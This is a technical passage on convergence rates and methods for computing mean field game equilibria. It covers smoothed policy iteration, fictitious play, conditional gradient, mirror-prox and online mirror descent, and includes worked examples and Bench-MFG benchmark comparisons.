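In a finite game, the population can also affect transition probabilities. Magnino and colleagues include a grid game in which agents can block one another. The probability that a move into a cell succeeds falls as the cell fills, and no agent can enter a cell that holds 18 per cent of the population. They note that such games fall outside the Lasry–Lions condition, whose definition assumes that transitions do not depend on the population.

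The uniqueness argument shows what goes wrong. Let $(q_1,m_1)$ and $(q_2,m_2)$ be two equilibria. If the crowd affects only costs, an agent who follows $q_1$ has the distribution $m_1$ whichever crowd surrounds it. Private costs then cancel when the agents swap crowds:

$$\big[J(q_1;m_2)-J(q_2;m_2)\big]+\big[J(q_2;m_1)-J(q_1;m_1)\big]=-\sum_{t,x}\big(f[m_1]-f[m_2]\big)(m_1-m_2).$$

Each bracket on the left is at least zero, because each policy is optimal in its own equilibrium. Monotonicity makes the right side at most zero. If transitions depend on the crowd, the equation fails, because an agent who follows $q_1$ in the other crowd does not have the distribution $m_1$. Averaging distributions, as SPI2 does, is also no longer justified, because the forward equation becomes nonlinear in the density and flow.

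In an epidemic example from Magnino and colleagues, people are either healthy or infected. A healthy person chooses an activity level $a$ between 0 and 1, gains $a$, and becomes infected with probability $0.5\,a\,i$, where $i$ is the infected share. An infected person loses 5 per period and recovers with probability 0.1. These gains and losses do not depend on the population distribution, so the monotonicity sum is zero for every pair of distributions. The game still has more than one equilibrium.

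Take a discount factor of 0.9. An infected person has nothing more to lose and is fully active, for a net cost of 4 per period. The discounted expected cost of an infection is then $4/0.19\approx21$ relative to staying healthy and inactive. Activity pays if the infected share is below $0.19/1.8\approx0.106$ and does not pay above it. There are two stationary equilibria:

- Nobody is infected and everyone is fully active.
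- About 10.6 per cent are infected, healthy people are indifferent, and their average activity is 0.224, which keeps the infected share constant.

For a healthy person who swaps policies between these equilibria, the left side of the swap equation is 7.8 and the right side is 0.

The benchmark also assumes that each policy generates a single stationary distribution, which fails in this game. Zero infection is always stationary, but under full activity an infected share of 80 per cent can be stationary too. An algorithm's result can depend on which of the two distributions it uses.

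Suppose that in every round the epidemic settles at its positive level whenever one exists. Starting from full activity, repeated best responses alternate between full activity and none. With the weights $2/(n+2)$, the average activity of healthy people goes 1, 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0.20, 0.47, 0.33, 0.25, and approaches 0.224 as the steps shrink. If the program instead carries the infected share from one round to the next, and that share ever reaches exactly zero, infection can never return, activity rises toward 1, and the algorithm ends at the disease-free equilibrium.

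## How fast does it converge, and can it be made faster?

Tang and Song's theorem guarantees that smoothed policy iteration approaches an equilibrium but gives no rate. In their runs, convergence was slower than linear, with each round removing a smaller fraction of the remaining error than the one before. This happens because round $n$ closes only a fraction of order $\zeta_n=2/(n+2)$ of the distance to equilibrium, and this weight shrinks as $n$ grows.

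### What the convergence proof implies

The proof shows that $\sum a_n/n$ is at most some finite number $S$, where $a_n$ is the squared gap between the greedy and the averaged policy. The sum of $1/n$ over the first $N$ rounds exceeds $\ln N$, so

$$\min_{n\le N}a_n\;\le\;\frac{S}{\ln N}.$$

This bound is very weak. It equals $S/6.9$ after 1,000 rounds, and a further tenfold reduction takes $10^{30}$ rounds. It also applies to the best round, not the last, so a program would have to store the policy with the smallest gap.

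The logarithm comes from the weights, not from the game. The descent argument allowed an error of $C/n^2$ per round for the movement of the crowd. But the crowd moves at most in proportion to $\zeta_n\sqrt{a_n}$, so the error is at most $C\zeta_n^2a_n$, and

$$\mathcal J(\bar q^{(n+1)})-\mathcal J(\bar q^{(n)})\le-\zeta_n\Big(\frac1{2\bar C}-C\zeta_n\Big)a_n .$$

If the weight is a constant $\zeta\le1/(4\bar CC)$, each round lowers the total cost by at least $\zeta a_n/4\bar C$, and the smallest squared gap in $N$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $N$. Both bounds hold even when the coupling is not monotone. As with constant damping, the difficulty is that $C$ is not known in advance.

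### Fictitious play as an optimisation method

Fictitious play has much stronger convergence rates in games whose coupling is monotone and has a potential. Finding the equilibrium of such a game is a convex optimisation problem, because it minimises a convex total cost over the convex set of pairs $(m,w)$ of density and flow that satisfy the Fokker–Planck equation.

The conditional gradient method, also called the Frank–Wolfe method, solves such problems in three repeated steps. It replaces the function by its linear approximation at the current point, minimises the approximation over the convex set, and moves part of the way toward the minimiser. Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, use a generalised version that linearises only the crowd potential and leaves the private cost as it is. At the average $(\bar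 m_k,\bar w_k)$, and with a final cost $g(x)$ that does not depend on the crowd, the problem to solve is

$$\min_{(m,w)}\int_0^T\!\!\int \Big[m\,L\Big(x,\frac wm\Big)+f[\bar m_k]\,m\Big]dx\,dt+\int g\,m(T)\,dx .$$

This is the expected cost of one agent who takes the crowd $\bar m_k$ as given, so its minimiser is the best response. Moving toward it with weight $1/(k+1)$ is fictitious play.

Convexity also makes exploitability an upper bound on the remaining error. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the excess of the total cost over its minimum and $\mathcal E_k$ the exploitability of the average. The linear approximation of a convex function never lies above the function, which gives $\varepsilon_k\le\mathcal E_k$. The method already computes a best response in every round, so computing this bound takes little extra work.

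### Rates for different weights

A step of weight $\zeta_k$ toward the best response lowers the total cost by $\zeta_k\mathcal E_k$ to first order, and the movement of the crowd adds an error of second order. Bonnans and colleagues bound that error by $C\zeta_k^2$, the standard estimate for conditional gradient methods. Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2022), in a paper with the same title, use the strong convexity of the private cost to show that the crowd moves little when the exploitability is small. Their error is $C\zeta_k^2\mathcal E_k$, so for small weights

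$$\varepsilon_{k+1}\le\varepsilon_k-\zeta_k(1-C\zeta_k)\,\mathcal E_k\le(1-\zeta_k+C\zeta_k^2)\,\varepsilon_k .$$

With $\zeta_k=p/(k+p)$, multiplying these factors gives a decay of order $k^{-p}$. With a constant weight $1/2C$, every round removes at least a fraction $1/4C$ of the excess, which is linear convergence. Since $C$ is unknown, Lavigne and Pfeiffer study three rules that adapt the weight during the run:

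- Line search chooses the weight that minimises the total cost between the current average and the best response.
- The quasi-Armijo–Goldstein rule tries $1,\tau,\tau^2,\dots$ for some $\tau<1$, until the total cost falls by at least a set fraction of $\zeta_k\mathcal E_k$.
- The exploitability rule sets the weight by a formula from $\mathcal E_k$, the distance between the average and the best response, and the Lipschitz constants of the coupling.

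All three give linear convergence. In the displacement game, line search reaches the equilibrium in one round. If the mean is 1 and $\theta=2$, the best response is −2, and putting weight $1/3$ on it moves the mean to 0.

Lavigne and Pfeiffer timed the rules on a two-dimensional game with 100 grid points in space and 42 in time, in which agents interact only through a price equal to ten times their mean velocity. The table gives the proven rates for $\varepsilon_k$ and the seconds each rule needed to bring the exploitability below each of two thresholds.

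| Weight in round $k$ | Rate, Bonnans and colleagues | Rate, Lavigne and Pfeiffer | Seconds to $10^{-3}$ | Seconds to $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(k+1)$ | $\ln k/k$ | $1/k$ | 346 | 3,379 |
| $2/(k+2)$ | $1/k$ | $1/k^2$ | 27 | 85 |
| $5/(k+5)$ | | $1/k^5$ | 11 | 17 |
| $10/(k+10)$ | | $1/k^{10}$ | 14 | 16 |
| $(k+1)^{-0.7}$ | | faster than any power | 9.5 | 15 |
| Quasi-Armijo–Goldstein | | linear | 9.1 | 13 |
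| Exploitability rule | | linear | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Line search | | linear | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The running times fit the convergence rates. Reducing the error tenfold took about ten times as long with the weight $1/(k+1)$ and about three times as long, close to $\sqrt{10}$, with the weight $2/(k+2)$. A larger $p$ does not always help, because the constant in front of $k^{-p}$ grows like $p^pe^{2Cp}$.

Both papers assume a periodic box, individual noise, a strongly convex private cost, and a crowd cost that is bounded, monotone, derived from a potential, and Lipschitz in the mean-square distance between densities. They also allow a bounded price with a convex potential. The price in the timed test is unbounded, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover that test.

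### Do these rates hold for smoothed policy iteration?

No published theorem gives such a rate for smoothed policy iteration. One is hard to prove because the greedy policy is not a best response, so its advantage over the averaged policy could be much smaller than the exploitability. But in Tang and Song's setting, a short calculation bounds the difference.

Let $G_n(t,x)=A_n(q^{(n+1)})-A_n(\bar q^{(n)})$ be the advantage of the greedy policy at one time and place, which is never negative. The cost-difference formula from the convergence proof expresses the exploitability as the advantage of the best response, averaged over the distribution $m^{BR}$ that the best response generates. No policy has a larger advantage at any point than the greedy one, so

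$$\mathcal E_n\le\int_0^T\!\!\int G_n\,m^{BR}dx\,dt\le\kappa_n\int_0^T\!\!\int G_n\,m^{(n+1)}dx\,dt ,$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the largest value of $m^{BR}/m^{(n+1)}$. Noise keeps the densities between positive bounds, so $\kappa_n$ is finite. The last integral is also what the descent argument says a round gains, per unit of weight. If the coupling is monotone, $\varepsilon_n\le\mathcal E_n$, and therefore

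$$\varepsilon_{n+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{\zeta_n(1-C\zeta_n)}{\kappa_n}\Big)\varepsilon_n .$$

This is Lavigne and Pfeiffer's inequality with the extra factor $\kappa_n$. As the iteration converges, $m^{BR}$ and $m^{(n+1)}$ approach the same equilibrium distribution, so $\kappa_n$ tends to 1. With the weights $2/(n+2)$, the excess cost therefore falls faster than $n^{-s}$ for every $s<2$, and with a small constant weight it converges to zero linearly. The same calculation works for SPI2, with the density of the greedy policy in place of $m^{(n+1)}$.

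The factor can still be large early on because, when noise is weak, a best response may send many agents to places the current population hardly reaches. In finite games $\kappa_n$ can be infinite, as in the earlier two-move example, where the greedy update improved the policy only at a position with no agents.

Line search is a natural way to speed up smoothed policy iteration, and it suits SPI2 better than SPI1. SPI2 averages densities and flows, so computing the total cost for a trial weight doesn't require solving any equation. In SPI1, each trial weight gives a new averaged policy, and finding its distribution requires another forward solve.

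### Local couplings and grids

A local crowd cost does not meet Lavigne and Pfeiffer's Lipschitz condition, because the density at one point can change a lot while the mean-square distance stays small. Saito and Nakamura extend the analysis to bounded, monotone local costs such as $C_1\min\{m^\alpha,\beta\}$ with $\alpha\ge1$, and $C_1$ may be as large as one likes. In return they require quadratic effort, possibly with a given drift. For undrifted effort $|q|^2/2$, the Cole–Hopf transformation $\phi=e^{-u/2\sigma}$ turns the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation into

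$$\partial_t\phi+\sigma\Delta\phi=\frac{f}{2\sigma}\,\phi ,$$

which is linear in $\phi$. Standard estimates for linear equations then bound the slope of the value function in every round, the step that had blocked earlier proofs.

For quadratic effort costs, the transformation gives an exact best response from one linear solve, so a round of fictitious play takes no more computation than a round of smoothed policy iteration. Tang and Song's one-dimensional tests all have quadratic effort costs. Smoothed policy iteration has the advantage when the effort cost is not quadratic or the noise is weak. If $\sigma=0.01$ and the value function varies by 20, then $\phi$ varies by a factor of $e^{1000}$, which ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent.

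Saito and Nakamura show that adaptive weights give linear convergence in one dimension. In higher dimensions, they prove that the excess cost falls like a power of $1/k$. The proof allows any exponent in two dimensions, but only exponents below 3/2 in three and below 6/5 in four. The rate weakens because the proof measures the movement of the crowd by its largest change in density, which is harder to control in higher dimensions.

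It looks avoidable for their main example. There the cost at a point changes by at most $L_f$ times the change in density at that point, so the second-order error in a round is at most

$$\frac{L_f}{2}\,\zeta_k^2\int_0^T\!\!\int|m_k-\bar m_k|^2\,dx\,dt ,$$

where $m_k$ is the distribution of the best response. Saito and Nakamura's own estimates bound this integral by a constant times $\mathcal E_k$ in any dimension. Lavigne and Pfeiffer's argument then gives linear convergence with line search, whatever the dimension.

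A computer works on a grid, which adds another error. Nakamura and Saito (2026), in *On the convergence rates of generalized conditional gradient method*, bound both errors together for a scheme based on the Cole–Hopf transformation with weights $k_2/(k+k_1)$, where $1\le k_2\le k_1$. After $k$ rounds, the distance between the computed and the true density is at most

$$C(k)\big[(\Delta t)^{\eta/2}+(\Delta x)^{\eta}\big]+\frac{C'}{(k+k_1)^{s/r}} ,$$

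where $\Delta t$ and $\Delta x$ are the grid spacings and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. In one dimension $s=k_2$ and $r=2$; in higher dimensions $r$ must exceed the dimension. If the solutions are smooth, the bracket improves to $\Delta t+\Delta x$, and to $\Delta t+(\Delta x)^2$ when there is also no drift and the cost depends on the density point by point.

The factor $C(k)$ can grow with the number of rounds, so under this bound further iteration on a fixed grid could make the result worse. Guaranteeing a given accuracy would require refining the grid along with the iteration, and the theory may demand an extremely fine grid. Nakamura and Saito's experiments stayed stable without this refinement, and they suspect that the growth comes from the proof. Their scheme does not conserve the total mass of the population exactly. Tang and Song's scheme uses exactly transposed matrices, so if the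 discretised coupling has a potential, the grid problem is itself a potential game. The iteration then converges to the equilibrium of that game, and the grid error does not grow with the rounds. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Liu and Pfeiffer that bounds the convergence of a discretised conditional gradient method independently of the grid.

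### Monotone games without a potential

Without a potential, there is no total cost to minimise. According to Saito and Nakamura, Yu and coauthors prove convergence rates for fictitious play in this case, but their proof requires a strongly monotone coupling, which excludes crowd costs such as $m^2$. Other methods need only ordinary monotonicity, but they must handle replies that rotate around the equilibrium.

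One remedy is to make agents respond to the next crowd instead of the current one. In *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2025) use a proximal point method for finite games. Written in costs, round $k$ finds the policy $q^{k+1}$ that satisfies

$$q^{k+1}=\arg\min_q\Big\{J(q;m^{k+1})+\lambda\sum_{t,x}m^q_t(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q^k_t(\cdot|x)\big)\Big\},\qquad m^{k+1}=M(q^{k+1}).$$

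Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p')=\sum_a p(a)\ln(p(a)/p'(a))$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises departures from the previous policy. Since $m^{k+1}$ depends on the new policy, every round requires solving a whole game, though the penalty makes that game easier.

In the planar displacement game with the quarter-turn coupling, for example, using the squared distance $\tfrac\lambda2|x-a_k|^2$ as the penalty multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\lambda/\sqrt{(1+\lambda)^2+\theta^2}$ each round. For $\theta=2$ and $\lambda=1$ this factor is 0.35, whereas plain best responses double the distance each round.

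Mirror-prox methods replace the implicit step by a prediction and a correction. Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues (2026), in *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria*, treat games with a single move. Let $c(m,x)$ be the cost of choosing $x$ in a crowd $m$. Each round has two steps:

1. Predict the next crowd by $\nu_k(x)\propto m_k(x)\,e^{-\lambda c(m_k,x)}$.
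2. Return to $m_k$ and update it with the costs of the predicted crowd: $m_{k+1}(x)\propto m_k(x)\,e^{-\lambda c(\nu_k,x)}$.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium shares are one third each. If the crowd starts with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the divergence of the equilibrium from the crowd is 0.0566. With $\lambda=0.5$, the prediction step alone raises the divergence to 0.0605, and repeating it would keep moving the crowd away from equilibrium. The corrected step lowers the divergence to 0.0530.

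For games that unfold over time, the primal–dual method applies the same correction to both the share of agents in each state–action pair and a function $u$ that serves as the value function. Each round raises the shares of pairs where the current cost plus the expected change in $u$ is low, then adjusts $u$ wherever the shares violate the forward equation. It then repeats both steps from the round's starting point, using the values predicted by the first pass. The method does not need to solve a control problem, but it allows the crowd to affect only costs, not transitions.

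Bayraktar and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the average of the predicted shares costs at most $c/K$ more than any competitor, when both face the crowd that the competitor generates. This does not bound exploitability directly, but a bound follows if the competitor is a mixture that puts weight $s$ on the average's best response and $1-s$ on the average itself. The best response's advantage over the average is then at most $c/(Ks)$ in the mixture's crowd, and switching to the average's own crowd changes that advantage by at most a constant times $s$. Choosing $s=1/\sqrt K$ gives an exploitability of order $1/\sqrt K$. Since the average may violate the forward equation slightly, the method must first recompute the distribution that the average's policy generates.

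| Method | Work in a round | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal point, *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* | Solve a penalised game | Last policy | None proved |
| Anchored method of Aydın and colleagues | One quadratic program | Last flow | $1/\sqrt K$ |
| Primal–dual mirror-prox of Bayraktar and colleagues | Two explicit updates | Average, after correction | $1/\sqrt K$ |

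Aydın and colleagues also construct a game in which their method converges no faster than this rate. They note that an algorithm can solve the penalised game inside the proximal point method at a linear rate. A guarantee for the last iterate removes the need to store an average, and it matters when the rounds represent a population that is learning. For computing an equilibrium, it may matter more that mirror-prox needs little computation per round.

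### Newton's method

Newton's method linearises both equations of the game at the current guess and solves for a correction. Near a solution it converges quadratically, so each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. If that constant is 1, an error of 0.1 falls to $10^{-8}$ in three rounds. To make the same reduction, a method that halves the error each round needs 24 rounds, and one whose error decays like $1/n^2$ needs about 3,000 times as many rounds as it took to reach 0.1.

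Newton's method converges quadratically when the solution is stable in Briani and Cardaliaguet's sense. It can therefore reach equilibria that smoothed policy iteration moves away from, such as the even spread in the circle game at $\theta=1.68$.

Newton's method may diverge when it starts far from a solution. Each Newton step also solves one linear system that couples all times and places, which is why the method was slower than policy iteration on the fine grid of Cacace and colleagues. A sensible combination is to run smoothed policy iteration from an arbitrary start and switch to Newton's method once the gap between the greedy policy and the averaged policy is small. No theorem gives the right moment to switch, so a program should keep the last averaged policy and return to it if a Newton step increases the error.

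## How do the methods behave in finite games when compared side by side?

The convergence proof for smoothed policy iteration does not cover finite games, where greedy policies can change abruptly and an equilibrium may require agents to randomise. Several related methods handle these difficulties in different ways, and Magnino and colleagues compared them on a common set of games called Bench-MFG.

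### What each method averages or softens

All of these methods use action values. Let $Q_k(x,a)$ be the expected remaining cost of an agent at $x$ who takes action $a$ now and follows the policy $q_k$ afterwards, while the crowd has distribution $m_k$. In plain policy iteration, every agent adopts the action with the lowest value.

Distribution-averaging policy iteration, described earlier under the name smooth policy iteration, averages only the crowd:

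$$m_k=(1-\lambda_k)\,m_{k-1}+\lambda_k\,m^{q_k}.$$

The weight $\lambda_k$ is either constant or $1/(k+1)$.

Boltzmann policy iteration averages nothing. It replaces the greedy choice by a softmax, which gives cheaper actions a higher probability without excluding the others:

$$q_{k+1}(a|x)=\frac{e^{-Q_k(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{-Q_k(x,b)/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly agents randomise. As $\tau$ tends to zero, the softmax approaches the greedy choice.

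Online mirror descent also uses a softmax, but applies it to the sum of all action values so far:

$$S_k=S_{k-1}+\alpha\,Q_k,\qquad q_{k+1}(a|x)\propto e^{-S_k(x,a)/\tau}.$$

This is the same as multiplying each action's current probability by $e^{-\eta Q_k(x,a)}$, with step size $\eta=\alpha/\tau$, and rescaling. If an action's $Q_k$ value stays higher than another's, its probability therefore falls in every round and eventually goes to zero.

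The methods behave differently in a game with a single choice. Commuters choose between a short road, which takes $10s$ minutes when a share $s$ of them uses it, and a long road, which always takes 8 minutes. At equilibrium, $s=0.8$ and both roads take 8 minutes. The table gives the share on the short road when the commuters start evenly split.

| Method | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
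| Plain policy iteration | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | alternates |
| Distribution averaging, $\lambda_k=1/(k+1)$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.70 | approaches 0.8 |
| Boltzmann, $\tau=1$ | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.12 | alternates |
| Boltzmann, $\tau=3$ | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 | approaches 0.63 |
| Online mirror descent, $\eta=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | approaches 0.8 |
| Online mirror descent, $\eta=2$ | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.99 | keeps oscillating |

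The row for distribution averaging shows the averaged crowd, but the greedy policy still sends everyone down one road. If everyone takes the short road, a commuter who switches saves 2 minutes. If everyone takes the long road, switching saves 8 minutes. The method therefore finds the equilibrium distribution but returns a policy that is far from equilibrium. Online mirror descent returns the equilibrium policy if the step size is below 1.25. Boltzmann policy iteration converges only at a high temperature, and then the share of commuters on each road differs from the equilibrium share.

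### Entropy regularisation

The wrong share of 0.63 is the exact equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which a penalty $\tau\sum_a q(a|x)\ln q(a|x)$ is subtracted from each agent's reward. This change is called entropy regularisation, and the penalty is lowest when the agent randomises evenly. If each agent makes only one decision, the best response in this game is exactly the softmax. Over several periods, the best response differs slightly from the softmax of ordinary action values. In the pseudocode of *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021), Boltzmann iteration applies the softmax to ordinary action values, while relative-entropy iteration uses values that include the penalties on later choices.

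The softmax is continuous, so the best response no longer jumps. *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this continuity to construct contractions for finite games, so that repeated best responses converge to the unique equilibrium of the regularised game. In the two-road example, the softmax response changes by at most $10/(4\tau)$ times the change in $s$, so the best-response loop is a contraction once $\tau$ exceeds 2.5 minutes.

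The next table shows how far the equilibrium moves. The last column gives the factor by which one round multiplies a small error, and the loop converges near the equilibrium only if the magnitude of this factor is below 1.

| Temperature $\tau$ (minutes) | Share on the short road | Exploitability in the original game (minutes) | Error factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | none (best response jumps) |
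| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.03 | −17 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.81 | −0.5 |

A temperature low enough to leave the equilibrium almost unchanged does not help the iteration converge here, but one high enough to ensure convergence moves about a sixth of the commuters to the long road.

Guan and colleagues penalise departures from a chosen reference policy $\rho$ instead of from even randomisation. In the one-choice case, the best response becomes proportional to $\rho(a|x)\,e^{-Q(x,a)/\tau}$. They propose that a coordinator who does not know the agents' rewards could use $\rho$ to steer a population. The reference policy can also remove the shift. If $\rho$ sends 80 per cent of commuters down the short road, the regularised equilibrium does too, at any temperature. Starting from even randomisation with $\tau=3$ and using each regularised equilibrium as the reference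 for the next gives shares of 0.63, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76, and the sequence tends to 0.8. This is the proximal point method from the previous section, and each round requires solving a whole regularised game.

Online mirror descent avoids the shift with less computation. Laurière and colleagues explain that a softmax of one round's action values can only produce a smoothed version of the equilibrium policy, whereas values summed over rounds can grow without limit and let the policy concentrate on the best actions.

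### Online mirror descent and monotone games

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, prove that online mirror descent converges in monotone games when learning runs in continuous time. A short calculation shows why monotonicity helps. Take a game in which the crowd affects only costs, with equilibrium policy $q^*$ and distribution $m^*$, and measure the distance of the current policy $q$ from equilibrium by

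$$D=\sum_{t,x}m^*_t(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^*_t(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q_t(\cdot|x)\big).$$

In continuous time, the logarithm of each action's probability falls at a rate equal to the action's value less the average value at that state. Summing over states and times shows that $D$ changes at the rate $J(q^*;m^q)-J(q;m^q)$, with time scaled so that the step size is 1. Separating the part that comes from the crowd gives

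$$\frac{dD}{ds}=-\big[J(q;m^*)-J(q^*;m^*)\big]-\sum_{t,x}\big(f[m^q]-f[m^*]\big)\big(m^q-m^*\big),$$

where $s$ is now the learning time. The bracket is at least zero because $q^*$ is optimal against $m^*$, and the sum is at least zero because the coupling is monotone. So $D$ never rises, and no potential is necessary.

In one-move rock-paper-scissors both terms are zero, and the shares circle the equilibrium at a constant $D$. With finite steps they drift outward. The previous section's mirror-prox example shows this drift, since its prediction step is one step of online mirror descent with $\eta=0.5$ and raised the divergence.

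A small change in the payoffs removes this problem. The library mfglib includes a version in which beating an agent counts twice as much as losing to one. According to mfglib's *API Documentation*, this version is based on a 1964 game by Shapley in which classical fictitious play does not converge. Shapley's game has two players, each with its own mixture of moves. In a single population, the monotonicity sum for the mfglib costs is $\tfrac12\sum(m-m')^2$, which is strictly positive whenever the crowds $m$ and $m'$ differ. The continuous-time convergence theorem in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020) therefore applies, even though fictitious play cycles in the two-player game.

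In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, online mirror descent converged much faster than fictitious play on games with up to hundreds of billions of states. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022) reports the same ranking for neural-network versions of both methods. The results in Bench-MFG are less favourable to online mirror descent.

### The games in Bench-MFG

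The benchmark uses stationary games, in which play continues forever and agents discount future costs. The named games cover the main kinds of coupling.

| Kind of game | Example | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Move Forward | Seven positions; higher positions are better; each step costs 0.1 |
| Contractive | Coordination | Two states; switching costs so much that nobody switches |
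| Monotone | Beach bar | $\alpha=5$ for crowding, $c_2=5$ for distance, $c_1=2$ for walking |
| Several equilibria | Two bars | $\alpha=60$ for company, $c_2=15$, $c_1=0.5$ |
| Potential | Four rooms | 11 × 11 grid with walls and doors; the only cost is $\ln m(x)$ |
| Cyclic | Rock-paper-scissors | Each state beats one other and loses to the third |
| Crowd affects transitions | Epidemic | Activity raises the risk of infection |
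| Crowd affects transitions | Blocked grid | A full cell cannot be entered |

Magnino and colleagues compared eight algorithms. Four rely on best responses or plain evaluation: repeated best responses, a damped version with a constant weight, fictitious play and plain policy iteration. Three others, distribution-averaging policy iteration, Boltzmann policy iteration and online mirror descent, were described above. The last, a particle swarm, searches directly for a policy with low exploitability. Each particle is a table of numbers that a softmax turns into a policy. In every round, each particle moves partly toward the best table it has found and partly toward the best table any particle has found.

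In a given game, every method starts from the same random policy and is scored by its exploitability after the last round. For the named games, Magnino and colleagues ran each setting of a method's parameters with four random seeds and reported the setting with the lowest average final score. This favours methods with more parameters to tune. Plain policy iteration, repeated best responses and fictitious play have none, online mirror descent has two and the particle swarm has four. The swarm also minimises exploitability itself, the quantity used to rank the methods.

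### Results on the named games

Magnino and colleagues plot the scores for the named games as curves and print numbers only for the particle swarm. They draw three conclusions about the methods:

- Fictitious play is robust and converges even in games that are not monotone.
- Online mirror descent often reaches low exploitability, especially in cyclic games, but is very sensitive to its parameters.
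- The particle swarm beats fictitious play on several of the games.

The behaviour of fictitious play has been described as surprising because theoretical guarantees are absent. The claim that they are absent is too strong for the two-bar game, because its coupling has a potential, which is enough for a guarantee in continuous games with a finite horizon. In the benchmark, online mirror descent and the particle swarm settled on different equilibria of this game. Exploitability is zero at both, so it does not show the difference. The swarm's exploitability was about $10^{-5}$ with only 50 particles. With more particles it was usually exactly $2^{-17}$, the spacing between neighbouring single-precision numbers from 64 to 128, so the remaining error is probably rounding.

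The results for rock-paper-scissors depart from the theory more clearly. Online mirror descent should circle or drift away from the equilibrium in the one-move game, yet it did particularly well on the benchmark's stationary version. When all three states hold equal shares, every state has cost zero, so any policy that keeps the shares equal is an equilibrium. Completely random play is such a policy if the available moves treat the three states alike. The benchmark's online mirror descent replaces its starting policy in the first round with a softmax of the first action values, so a high temperature makes the population play almost at random from then on. A parameter search that selects for low final exploitability could well choose a high temperature, in which case little of the good score would come from learning.

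The four-room game has the same property. A blocked move presumably leaves the agent where it was. A random step is then as likely to lead from one cell to another as back, so random play spreads the population evenly over all the free cells. This makes the crowding cost the same everywhere, and since walking has no cost, random play is an exact equilibrium. The solution that Magnino and colleagues show for this game, found by online mirror descent, is also an even spread.

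Greedy methods do worse in such a game. When the population is evenly spread, all actions are equally good, and the benchmark's best-response routine breaks the tie by taking the first action in its list, "up". A population at the equilibrium would then move into the upper walls. The particle swarm also did poorly, because the policy has several hundred parameters. Its exploitability on one type of processor was 0.99 with 50 particles and 0.64 with 800.

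The convergence theory does not cover games in which the crowd affects transitions. Magnino and colleagues show the solutions found by particle swarm for the epidemic game and by Boltzmann policy iteration for the blocked grid. Both methods can return randomised policies, which helps in the epidemic game because healthy people are indifferent between activity levels at the equilibrium with infection.

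The blocked grid has a range of equilibria. An agent loses 1 per period anywhere except at the target cell, plus 0.1 for trying to move, and no one can enter a cell that holds at least 18 per cent of the population. Suppose the target holds 18 per cent and everyone stands still. The other 82 per cent lose 1 in every period, but they cannot get in and would lose more by trying, so nobody gains by moving. The same reasoning holds for any larger share at the target, including 100 per cent, when nobody loses anything. All these outcomes have zero exploitability. Magnino and colleagues report that everyone is at rest in the equilibrium they found.

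### Results on random games

Magnino and colleagues also test the methods on randomly generated games. They draw basic transition probabilities and rewards, then either add a random linear function of the distribution to them or multiply them by such a function. The table gives the average final exploitability over ten games of each type. The first letter of each type marks the crowd's effect on the transitions as additive (A) or multiplicative (M), and the second does the same for the rewards.

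| Method | 5 states, A/M | 5 states, M/M | 25 states, A/A | 25 states, M/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best responses | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped best responses | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Plain policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Distribution-averaging policy iteration | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
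| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

Distribution-averaging policy iteration has the worst average on the first type of game and comes sixth on the second, but it comes third on both types with 25 states. Its average of 0.32 on the second type is misleading because it comes almost entirely from one game. The standard deviation is three times the mean, which is the largest possible ratio for ten non-negative numbers and occurs only when nine of them are zero. So the method practically solved nine of the games and ended with an exploitability of about 3.2 in the tenth. Plain policy iteration and repeated and damped best responses have the same ratio, and their single failures were 0.4 to 0.7. The ranking among these four methods therefore depends on one failed game for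 each.

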